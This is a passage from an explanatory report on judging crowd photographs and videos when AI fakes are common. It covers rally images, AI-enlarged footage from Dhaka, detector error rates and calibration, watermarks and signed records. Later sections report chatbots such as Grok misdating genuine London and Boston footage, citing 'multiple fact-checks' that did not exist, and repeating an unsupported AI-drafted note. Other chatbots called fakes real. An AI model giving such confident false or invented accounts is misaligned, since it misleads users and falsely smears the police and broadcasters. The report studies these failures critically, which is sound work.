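or about one in 170. Adding more sources with the same possible origin could never reduce it below 0.005, or one in 200. An AI system that finds twenty copies of a picture should therefore spend its effort on finding who took it and whether anyone else photographed the same scene.

In Detroit, rival organisations photographed the crowd from different positions, so their images were very unlikely to have a common origin. Lathia's video, which he posted less than half an hour before the photograph, is weaker evidence because both came from the same campaign. The millions of views of Callesto's post add no evidence, since each viewer saw the same claim.

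### The military parade of June 2025

Trump's opponents made the same mistake the following year. On 14 June 2025 he hosted a military parade in Washington for the US Army's 250th anniversary. The next day the Pentagon posted a photograph of a dense crowd around the Washington Monument and thanked "HUNDREDS OF THOUSANDS" of Americans for coming. *Liberals Wrongly Claim Large Crowd at Military Parade Was AI* (Dirks, 2025) describes two posts that called the picture fake or photoshopped and drew 2.7 million and 5 million views in a day.

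NewsGuard, the company that published Dirks's article, compared the photograph with seven others taken from different angles and found similar crowds. Two detectors put the chance that the photograph was AI-generated at 1.5% and 2.2%.

The critics were wrong about the Pentagon's photograph, but they may have been right to doubt its attendance figure. The Associated Press reported that organisers had expected as many as 200,000 people, and that bad weather seemed to have kept attendance far below the early predictions.

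### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage gained by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018. The term implies a deliberate lie, but someone who sincerely believes the evidence is fake can gain the same advantage.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested the tactic with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, that falsely dismissed the story. One version of the statement appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and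 the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

After written reports, appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and attacking opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

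The tactic mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that test, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, the politician blamed opponents. Schiff and colleagues think people find video harder to dismiss, but the politician's statements also differed. The politician called the video a deepfake, which someone would have had to make, but only had to deny the story in the written report.

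Other results also limit what the experiments prove:

- False claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence.
- They gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but their lead of 0.06 over a simple denial could have been chance.
- Only the last experiment, which asked more clearly about belief, found that the claims made people doubt the incident. Belief fell from 44% to about 36%.
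- In one experiment, a fact-check removed the gain, which was only 0.08 standard deviations to begin with.

The small difference from a simple denial matters most here, because politicians may benefit from denying a story in any way, and the existence of convincing fakes may add little.

A newer experiment did find an effect with video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

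Nobody in that experiment saw the clip without a response, so the false claim may not have raised the ratings. The apology may have lowered them instead, because apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting it. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the difference in ratings to people suspecting that the clip was fake. Neither team tested a still photograph or a disputed crowd, so their results are only indirect evidence about how many people Trump persuaded.

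### Do fakes weaken genuine pictures?

The philosopher Don Fallis argues that fakes do harm even when nobody makes a false accusation. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he claims that they reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain that his measure of information is a likelihood ratio. For a picture of a crowd, it is

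P(picture | crowd) / P(picture | no crowd).

The numerator is the probability that such a picture would appear if the crowd existed, and the denominator is the same probability if the crowd did not exist.

Suppose the first probability is 90%. If fakes are difficult to make, the second might be 1%, for a ratio of 90. If fakes become easy to make and the second rises to 10%, the ratio falls to 9. A viewer who began undecided would be 90% confident that the crowd was real instead of 99%, though the genuine picture has not changed. Fallis compares this to harmless snakes that look like venomous coral snakes, since a predator learns less from bright stripes as the harmless snakes become more common.

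Fallis told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing" if fakes became cheap and easy enough to make. In *Real Fakes* (2022), the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris goes further and argues that the probable existence of fakes is enough to threaten knowledge. On that view, the Detroit photograph could lose some of its value as evidence even though nobody had faked a crowd there.

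Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that fakes reduce the information in a picture, but deny that the loss is a serious threat. They argue that most photographs remain accurate because photographers and viewers usually both want them to be, deception takes more effort than pointing a camera, and professions such as photojournalism punish people who cheat. Trusting pictures can also be sensible when fakes are common, as long as believing a fake does little harm.

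The argument from effort has weakened since 2022. Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake video required special hardware, editing skill and a lot of time, and conceded that viewers might react differently if fakes became as easy to make as honest pictures. Anyone can now generate a still picture of a crowd by typing a sentence. The argument about harmless fakes also fits political crowd pictures poorly, because the people who share them often want to mislead.

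In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) gives a different reason for calm: trust in recordings depends partly on social norms. This fits Detroit better, because the agency photographers put their names to their pictures and their employers had reputations to lose.

By Fallis's measure, combining independent pictures can make up for most of the lost evidence. If each picture has a ratio of 9, two independent pictures have a combined ratio of 81, almost as much as the 90 that a single picture had when fakes were rare. Photographs are therefore still useful when fakes are easy to make, but independent views become more necessary. This remedy works only where several people had cameras, which is common at a campaign rally but less so at a private meeting.

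### A genuine photograph is not a count

All this evidence showed that a large crowd came to the airport, but not how large it was. The usual figure of 15,000 came from the Harris campaign (BridgeDetroit, 2024), which posted it on X without explaining how it was estimated. ABC News reported that the airport authority, which might have offered a second estimate, referred questions about crowd size back to the campaign.

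Other outlets repeated the number without giving its original source. WEMU's *Harris and Walz take presidential campaign to Detroit* (2024) stated "about 15,000" as a fact, and the television station WTOL credited the estimate to the Associated Press. The 'Gander's *Thousands of Michiganders pack inside Detroit airline hangar* gave it as a minimum, "at least 15,000", while Allen's *5 Takeaways from the Kamala Harris-Tim Walz Visit to Detroit* gave it as a maximum, "nearly 15,000". As with the figure of 185,000 for São Paulo, these reports almost certainly repeat one estimate.

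Some local journalists were more cautious. ClickOnDetroit's *‘When we fight, we win’* (2024) reported only "thousands", and the Detroit Free Press wrote that "several thousand" people had queued hours before the rally. These descriptions are consistent with 15,000 but don't confirm it. Trump wrote that the crowd in the picture "looked like 10,000 people", which was an impression of the people in the frame, not an estimate of attendance.

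An analyst could make an independent estimate with the area-times-density method, measuring the site on an aerial map and estimating the density from the agency photographs, though the hangar roof put part of the crowd in shadow. At two people per square metre, 15,000 people would fill 7,500 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. At four, they would fill half that area.

Genuine pictures can also mislead about crowd size, depending on when they were taken. Joffe-Block reports that the Harris campaign made its own misleading comparison that month, between a Harris rally and a Trump rally at the same venue in Atlanta. The pictures of Trump's crowd were real, but they were taken before the seats had filled.

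## A genuine rally video enlarged with AI (Dhaka, 2025)

Somebody used AI to make the crowd in a video of a real march in Dhaka, Bangladesh, many times larger. The street, banner and buildings matched the original. Edits like this are harder to catch than wholly invented scenes because the video can pass many of the usual checks even though the crowd size is false.

### The march and its enlarged version

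Supporters of the Awami League marched at 7:30 a.m. on 15 April 2025, eight months after mass protests forced the party's leader, Sheikh Hasina, from power. Munmun reports in *AI Used to Inflate Crowds in Awami League Rally Video* that fewer than a hundred people took part. Channel 24, a Bangladeshi broadcaster, called the march a "flash rally".

Two days later, a Facebook page using the name of the president of the party's student wing posted a 16-second clip of the march. The clip drew more than 300,000 views. A profile using the name of a former member of parliament posted a 31-second version with a song over it, and another copy reached nearly 400,000 views. In these clips, thousands of people seemed to fill the street. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the clips showed more than 20 times as many people as were actually there.

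Munmun's organisation, Dismislab, checks facts in Bangladesh. Its staff took still frames from the video and searched the web for matching pictures. They found other edited copies and several news reports with the original footage, all from 15 April. They could then compare the edited footage with the original.

The original and viral videos showed a banner with the same design and organisers' names, and the same tall buildings, electricity poles and half-built footbridge in the same places. Both also showed someone holding a banner upside down. But two men in the original, one in red and one in black, had become women in the viral version. Its faces blurred when the team zoomed in, the lettering on the buses had disappeared, and new audio had replaced the chants. The viral crowd had almost no empty space, although the original had visible gaps and thinned out towards the back.

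Munmun does not explain how anyone arrived at "fewer than a hundred", and the cameras may have missed some marchers. But the crowd was loose and thinned out towards the back, so they are unlikely to have missed thousands. Written descriptions would have been a poor substitute for the footage, since a YouTube channel that covered the small march called it "a massive rally".

### Why the right place and date did not help

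A simple location check discredited the video of the supposed Albanian protest, because the buildings in it were in Spain. Checking the location and date would not have revealed the alteration to the Dhaka video. A fact-checker who matched the footbridge and towers to Rampura, the district where the march took place, would have been correct about the location, and one who looked up the date would have found real news reports of the march.

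The likelihood ratio explains why neither finding bears on the count. To choose between unedited and enlarged footage of the same march, the relevant ratio is

P(buildings match | unedited) / P(buildings match | enlarged).

An editor who adds people to a street has no reason to move the buildings, so the probability that the buildings match is close to 1 whether or not the crowd was enlarged, and the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. The same match would be strong evidence against the video coming from another city, but the question here was whether the crowd had been enlarged.

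Calculating how many people could fit in the space would not have exposed the edit either. At two people per square metre, 2,000 marchers need 1,000 square metres, or 100 metres of a road ten metres wide. Someone had to find another view of the crowd to catch the false count.

Wholly generated videos sometimes show places that don't exist. Munmun mentions a video of "thousands" at an anti-immigration protest in Australia whose setting matched no real site. But image generators can also draw real landmarks. Full Fact found that a generated clip of "more than 500 people" protesting in Birmingham showed the city's library in the background.

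Dismislab found the same technique again after the Awami League's banned student wing held a mourning procession in Dhaka on 1 August. A Facebook post appeared to show an enormous procession at two different moments. In *AI-edited photo exaggerates crowd at mourning procession*, Mou Das notes that everyone in the front row had the same expression and the same arm and leg positions in both. Two detectors gave a 99% probability that the image was AI-generated. A keyword search then found a video with the same people in front and far fewer behind them. The video gave some idea of the real crowd's size, which the detectors could not.

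### How altered crowds affect viewers

In *Seeing is Deceiving?*, Scholz and Weidmann (2025) tested whether such edits change what people believe about a protest. According to Munmun's account of the study, they started with 814 authentic photographs from eight protest movements in Chile and Lebanon, with at least ten photographs per event. They then made the crowds larger or smaller using segmentation software, which marks the regions of an image that belong to each kind of object, and a diffusion model, which can redraw a chosen region. Participants looked at series of social media images and rated the size of the protest.

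Pictures edited to enlarge the crowd led to higher estimates than the unmodified pictures did, and pictures edited to shrink it led to lower ones. Opponents of a protest can use the same tools to make it look smaller, so an AI system that finds signs of editing cannot assume that the true crowd was smaller than the picture shows.

Viewers can't be expected to notice either. Amreeta Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that American adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. The swapped men and blurred faces in Dhaka were useful clues, but better generators will leave fewer.

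### Detectors on pictures that people share

A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and generated images, so its accuracy depends on how closely a new picture resembles those examples. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and AI models on pictures that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events. The test set contained 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

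The ten dedicated visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. Eight general-purpose AI models, the kind that can also run a chatbot, caught 52% on average and wrongly flagged 6%. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

These results are much worse than those from cleaner tests. One detector had an average accuracy of 95% on eight other collections of images but 61% on this one, counting fakes and real photographs equally. The new figures also may not hold for fakes that nobody has exposed, which could be easier or harder to detect. Yu and colleagues could include only fakes with a documented origin, such as a creator's disclosure or a published investigation.

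Partial edits were especially hard to detect. The team also had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and a detector passed a pair only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors accepted both. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles to suggest that a fire hazard had gone, and none of the 24 detectors told the versions apart. In a smaller test of a single detector, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also found better performance on fully generated images than on partly edited ones.

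*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) offers an explanation. Many AI editing tools compress the whole picture into a compact code and rebuild it, even when the user wants to change only one corner. This leaves faint traces throughout the picture, which detectors learn to recognise instead of the invented content. When real photographs were put through this process with no other changes, detectors flagged 91% of them as fake. Replacing all the invented pixels with real ones changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

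For crowd pictures, this causes errors in both directions. A detector may flag a genuine photograph that someone sharpened with an AI tool, even though every person in it is real. It may also miss a thousand people added with AI if the editor then pastes the original pixels back everywhere else, because that removes most of the trace the detector relies on. A flag therefore supports only the claim that AI altered the image, not the claim that AI altered the number of people in it.

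General-purpose models also use clues outside the scene. Yu and colleagues tested models on 126 AI images, both as posted and cropped to the picture alone. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' average detection rate by 13 percentage points. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the rate fell by 45 points. A user who crops a post before uploading it may therefore remove the best evidence.

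### Watermarks and signed records

An invisible watermark is a pattern that an AI tool adds to an image, video or sound as it creates it. People cannot see or hear it, but matching software can find it. Full Fact found Google's version, SynthID, in both the pictures and the sound of the Birmingham clip. The software checks for a specific signal that an ordinary camera would not normally produce, whereas a detector infers AI use from general appearance.

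A watermark is therefore strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited the file. A missing watermark proves little, because many AI images come from tools that never add one. Techlicious reports Google's figure of more than 100 billion watermarked files, but warns readers not to read a missing flag as "not AI". A checker can also miss watermarks that it isn't able to read. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini chatbot could recognise only content from Google's own tools, even after other companies had begun to use SynthID.

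*Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos* (Sarwar, 2026) describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed more than half of the pictures from Meta's own image generator after a simple crop.

False alarms also happen. Full Fact (2026) found five images, shared by politicians, that Google's tool labelled as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Some errors come from the chatbot that relays the result. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from Gemini about the same doctored White House image, and on the second attempt the chatbot did not mention SynthID. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini seemed to mix up results for different files in one conversation. Checking each file in a new conversation is safer, and using the watermark software directly is safer still.

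Unlike detectors and watermarks, a valid signed provenance record can provide positive evidence that nobody has changed a picture since a particular device signed it. Under the C2PA standard, which companies market as Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file, then adds a digital signature. Any later change to the picture or the record makes the signature invalid.

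If the broadcaster's camera in Dhaka had signed its footage, anyone with the signed file could have shown that the footage of the loose crowd was the original. But a screenshot or re-upload often loses the signature, so a picture without one may still be genuine. A valid signature also doesn't guarantee an honest caption or a fair choice of frame.

| Tool | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
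|---|---|---|
| Detector | AI may have made or processed the image | Little, especially if the image is partly edited |
| Invisible watermark | A particular company's AI tool probably made or edited the file | Very little, because many tools add none |
| Signed record (C2PA) | The file has the recorded history, and nobody has changed it since signing | Almost nothing, because most files have no record or have lost it |

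Social media platforms use some of these signals to label posts. Under the rules Munmun described in October 2025, Meta displayed a label directly on fully AI-generated posts but put the notice in a menu for partly edited ones, which would include a real video with an enlarged crowd. TikTok required creators to label realistic content that AI had generated or heavily edited, and automatically labelled uploads from certain AI platforms. The Dhaka videos had no label on either service. A missing label, like a missing watermark, should therefore count for little as evidence that a video is genuine.

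### From a flag to a probability

A user who learns that a detector has flagged a picture wants to know the chance that it is fake. The detector's error rates are not enough to answer that, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among pictures of this kind. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 10% of the pictures are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Among 1,000 pictures:

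- 100 are fake, of which the detector flags 90 and misses 10
- 900 are real, of which it flags 45 and accepts 855

It flags 135 pictures, and 90 of them (67%) are fake. Of the 865 it does not flag, 10 (about 1%) are fake.

Odds give the same answer in one line. The odds of fakery before the test are 10 to 90, or 1/9. A flag is 18 times more probable for a fake than for a real picture (0.90/0.05), so its likelihood ratio is 18. The rule is

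odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

which gives 1/9 × 18 = 2, or two to one in favour of a fake. Without a flag, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and the odds fall to about 0.012.

The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. If only 1% of the pictures were fake, a picture flagged by the same detector would have a 15% chance of being fake. If half were fake, the chance would be 95%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through the same problem for software that looks for AI-written essays. When 1% of essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of the essays the software flags are AI-generated, but that share rises to 95% in a population where AI essays are more common.

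Real detectors do worse than the illustrative one. The next table keeps the base rate at 10% and uses the rates Yu and colleagues measured.

| System | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of AI after a flag | Chance of AI without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| Average visual detector | 28% | 12% | 2.4 | 21% | 8% |
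| Average general-purpose model | 52% | 6% | 9.3 | 51% | 5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 38 | 81% | 4% |

With the average visual detector, four out of five flagged pictures would be real. The 81% for Gemini-3.8-Flash looks much better but is uncertain, because it rests on only ten false alarms among 638 photographs. Chance variation in the number of false alarms alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 89%.

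A clean result from any of these systems gives little reassurance, especially about edited crowds. If the illustrative detector caught only 20% of partial edits, and 10% of the pictures were partially edited, a picture with a clean result would still have an almost 9% chance of being edited.

The same arithmetic explains why finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose, again for illustration, that a checker detects a watermark in 40% of fakes and in one real picture per thousand. Detecting one has a likelihood ratio of 400 and raises the probability of fakery from 10% to 98%, while detecting none lowers it only to about 6%. If the checker wrongly reported a watermark in one real picture per hundred, a detection would raise the probability only to 82%, so false alarms like the ones Full Fact uncovered matter a lot.

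Running more detectors helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' test of 24 systems, at least three-quarters of the systems labeled the same AI image "real" for 37% of the AI images. If each system had kept its error rate but the errors had been independent, this would have happened for only about 12%. The two scores of 99% for the Dhaka procession are therefore not two separate pieces of evidence. Adding a different type of detector can help. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed. But in more than half of the pairings of a visual detector with a general-purpose model, flagging an image when either one flagged it was no better than using the general-purpose model alone, because of the extra false alarms.

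A very capable model can have the same weakness. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait in its test. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 15 of the 66 real photographs, or 23%. At those rates, if 10% of a set of pictures were fake, only 33% of the pictures it flagged would be fake.

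### Why "68% fake" is not a 68% chance

Many detectors return a score instead of a yes or no. The score comes from a network trained to separate real images from fake ones, and it isn't necessarily a probability. A score of 0.68 means a 68% chance that a picture is fake only if about 68% of the pictures with that score are fake, which someone has to check on pictures of known origin.

Image quality is one reason the check can fail. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) shows that both the average score and its spread change with the quality of the picture, so the same score can mean different things for a sharp original and a copy of a copy. The proposed remedy is to fit one bell curve to the scores of real images and another to those of fakes, both at the quality of the picture in question, and compare the curves' heights at the observed score. If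 the fake curve is twice as high as the real one at a score of 0.68, the likelihood ratio is 2. With a base rate of 10%, the probability that the picture is fake is then 18%.

A tool calibrated on one collection of images does not stay calibrated on another with a different share of fakes. Suppose a tool is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half real and half fake. A score of 0.68 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. With that ratio, a picture with this score has a 19% chance of being fake if 10% of the collection is fake, and an 89% chance if 80% is.

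Developers can often calibrate a detector without rebuilding it. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) applies its correction to nine existing detectors. For disputed crowds, the calibration images would need to include enlarged and thinned-out crowds, in the compressed copies that people share. Until someone has done that, an AI system can report that a detector scored the picture 0.68, but it should not tell the user there is a 68% chance the picture is fake.

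## AI chatbots that misdated real crowds (London and Boston, 2025)

Many people who doubt a picture ask a chatbot about it instead of running a detector. On X they can do this publicly by tagging Grok in a reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 such exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that 17.8% were requests to verify a claim. In September and October 2025, Grok twice told users that new footage of a political crowd was several years old. Both videos were genuine, and people used Grok's answers to accuse the police and a broadcaster of lying.

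### The police video from London

On 13 September 2025 the Metropolitan Police posted a video of officers with riot shields confronting a crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally. A user asked Grok when and where the footage was from. According to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025), Grok replied that it "appears to be from an anti-lockdown protest in London's Trafalgar Square" on 26 September 2020. Other users received and shared similar answers, although Grok gave the correct date in many other threads. The false claim received two million views, according to an Alan Turing Institute report cited in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*.

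The police replied that the scene was the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue, about five minutes' walk from Trafalgar Square. Full Fact confirmed this from a statue of the 8th Duke of Devonshire that stands there. The statue showed that Grok had the wrong place, but it could not show what year the scene was filmed.

Graham (2025), in *Fact check*, collected evidence about the date for the PA news agency. Some of it is much stronger than the rest:

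- **Hoardings.** Google Street View images show hoardings outside a building on Horse Guards Avenue in January 2018, August 2019 and June 2022, but the police video shows none. If they stayed up throughout, the video can't be from 2020.
- **Other videos.** Footage that people filmed that afternoon shows the same police fencing at the same spot. Police put up such fencing for a particular event, so a match would be a strange coincidence if the video were five years old.
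- **A helicopter.** Its registration is visible in the video, and flight-tracking data place it beside the junction at about 14:49, 13 minutes before the police posted the footage. This fits the police account, though a helicopter would probably have been watching a large rally anyway.
- **Shadows.** They roughly match the sun's position at 14:49 on 13 September. But the sun takes almost the same path on that date every year, and 26 September is only 13 days later, so the shadows barely help to choose between 2025 and 2020.

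The video showed a clash at one barrier, so it could not have supported an attendance estimate even with the right date. Police estimated at the time that 110,000 to 150,000 people attended the protest, according to Full Fact.

### The draft note about Boston

Five weeks later, on 18 October, opponents of President Trump held "No Kings" protests across the United States. The television channel MSNBC showed an aerial view of a large crowd on Boston Common, a public park. Organisers estimated that crowd at 125,000, according to PolitiFact (2025).

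The clip spread on X, where somebody's AI bot proposed a Community Note for it. Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write and rate, and AI bots have also been able to write them since September 2025. X displays a note only if people who disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies the bot as "Zesty Walnut Grackle", one of eight that used X's official interface for AI writers. More than three-quarters of the notes written since September, by both people and bots, still had no rating.

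Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, reproduced the draft, which began, "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally". According to the draft, the real rally had also drawn tens of thousands of people. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that none of the three links below the text supported the claim that the footage was old. Judging by their visible addresses, one led to a Wikipedia article on the Boston Free Speech Rally of August 2017, and another to a Reuters report on the No Kings protests. Such pages can show that both events took place, but not which one is in the video.

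The draft was never approved, but Grok repeated its claim to many users. BBC Verify concluded that the draft was apparently Grok's source. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) adds that Grok cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist.

People then shared screenshots of the draft and Grok's replies. One post on 19 October attributed the accusation of fraud to unnamed "analysts" and included a picture of the draft, which still showed the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". Even so, The Alaska Current (2025) quotes a user who praised the note for "calling out MSNBC as frauds". The same day, Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". His post later disappeared from his account.

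Someone looking into the video on 19 October could have found what seemed to be half a dozen sources for the 2017 date:

| What a user could find | What it looked like | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Community Note | A correction by volunteers | One bot's unapproved draft |
| Three links | References for the date | Pages that did not support it |
| Grok's replies | A separate check by an AI system | Apparently the draft |
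| "Multiple fact-checks" | Work by several organisations | Nothing |
| "Analysts" | Expert opinion | No named expert; a screenshot of the draft |
| Cruz's post | A senator's own knowledge | The screenshots, according to CJR |

The last row is less certain than the others because Cruz's office did not reply to PolitiFact. But nobody in this chain is known to have compared the MSNBC clip with any footage from 2017, so the repetition added no evidence, as with the copied photographs in Detroit.

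X's rules also made it harder to confirm that the footage was real. Wack and Warren (2026) explain in *Fact-check?* that X displays only notes that mark a post as misleading, so a note confirming that a post is true never appears, even if it is rated well. Volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on the 29,294 posts in the paper's sample, and X displayed none of them. For the Boston footage, Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) records a note that linked to similar video from 18 October. One participant rated the note helpful on the evening of 19 October. If the note's writer marked the MSNBC clip as accurate, X could not have shown the note beneath the clip.

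### How journalists established the Boston date

The time of the broadcast does not show when the footage was filmed. PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC aired the footage at about 11:35 on 18 October, but the accusation was that MSNBC had aired old footage that day. MSNBC's statement that the video was new is also weak evidence, because MSNBC was the network being accused.

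BBC Verify ran several frames through reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. All the copies it found dated from after the protest. This supports a 2025 date, but BBC Verify warns that old footage can be missing from search results or may never have been online before.

The landmarks were more useful. Thompson compared the clip with aerial footage from August 2017, when barricades kept counter-protesters away from a small rally at the park's Parkman Bandstand. The No Kings crowd had gathered in a different part of the park.

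The strongest evidence came from local television. NBC10 broadcast an aerial view of the rally live at 11:15, twenty minutes before MSNBC's clip. PolitiFact found similar views on four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire, and BBC Verify matched the signs, the tent and the position of the stage. A stage and tents put up for one day identify an event much better than a permanent building does. The broadcasts are not all independent evidence, because CNN credited its pictures to one of the Boston stations and other channels may also have shared a camera.

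Anyone who accepted Grok's date would have discarded some of the best evidence about the size of the 2025 crowd. They might also have applied the Boston police commissioner's 2017 estimate of 40,000 counter-protesters to the picture. But the correct date does not confirm the organisers' figure of 125,000.

### Why a chatbot can choose the wrong year

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test that suggests one cause of such errors. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 queries produced the right place, date and photographer. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words, whereas a reverse image search compares visual patterns. One confused a kitchen in Morocco after an earthquake with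 a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

A description such as "aerial view of a large protest on Boston Common" fits both the 2017 and 2025 protests. If Grok searched using such a description, the draft note would have matched the words closely and supplied a date. This is a guess about Grok's internal process, but it would explain why an unsupported note had so much influence.

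The computer scientist Peter Bentley told BBC Verify that when footage is new, a chatbot may not have enough accurate information to answer correctly, and gives a plausible answer anyway. Speed makes this worse because early users tend to get an answer before anyone has published a careful check. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Where X eventually displayed a note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok corrected itself on Boston by 20 October and began to cite BBC Verify, so its later answers were right but did not independently confirm the BBC's work.

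Grok's overall record is better than these two cases suggest. *@Grok Is This True?* found that its public replies agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. Wack and Warren cite newer figures of 57.9% and 59.3%, from 188 posts, which nearly close the gap. But these figures may not apply to pictures. In Wack and Warren's own sample, only 5% of the questions Grok answered were about the authenticity of an image or video. The news site Indicator says Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story.

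### Full Fact's trial of five models

In February 2026 Full Fact began testing chatbots on the claims it was investigating. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. They asked again after publication to see whether the models would use the article.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some involved several models, so the published list contains 67 wrong answers, 60 from before publication and 7 from after. At least seven of the claims were about crowds.

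| Claimed subject | True subject | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Anti-Reform" rally in Wigan | AI-generated image | Grok: real. Gemini 3.1 Pro: the back of a bus. ChatGPT: a car boot sale |
| Cost of living protest | AI-generated video | Grok: real, both before and after the fact-check |
| Muslims praying in London streets | AI-generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok: real |
| Human chain around an Iranian power plant | Fake picture | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok: real. Grok repeated this after the fact-check |
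| Protest in Albania | Football fans in Spain | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok: the Albanian protest |
| Unite the Kingdom march, May 2026 | Unite the Kingdom march, September 2025 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models: May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated this after the fact-check |
| Protest in Southampton | Religious procession in Poland | Gemini 3.1 Pro: the Southampton protest. Gemini 2.5 Pro: a farmers' protest in Poland |

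In 2025 Grok attributed new footage to an old protest. Four models in the trial made the opposite error, attributing old footage to a new protest. Anyone who trusted those four models could have estimated attendance in May 2026 from footage of the September 2025 crowd.

The models also accepted several fake crowds as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called a genuine video of a market fire AI-generated. None of the listed errors before or after publication involved a model calling a genuine crowd AI-generated, but in the Tow Center's test, every model called at least one genuine news photograph AI-generated.

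The published account does not give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate. If Full Fact asked 100 questions and all five models answered each one, the 60 wrong answers before publication would be 12% of all answers, but if it asked 400, they would be 3%. Fact-checkers also choose mostly dubious claims, so the trial is a poor measure of how often chatbots reject true ones.

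OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is important because the two strange answers about Wigan suggest that those models never saw the picture, which showed a packed square and not the back of a bus. The test may have measured how they respond to a link they can't open. But ordinary users paste links too, and a wrong description is a bad response to an inaccessible picture.

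Google also objected to the use of the developer interface and called the models "out-of-date". It retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google did this after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest does not show what a user would have been told on the first day. Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the Gemini 3 generation, which Full Fact described as Google's most recent, so the objection about age applies better to the two 2.5 models. X did not respond.

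*@Grok Is This True?* found that versions of Grok available through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

### Newer tests

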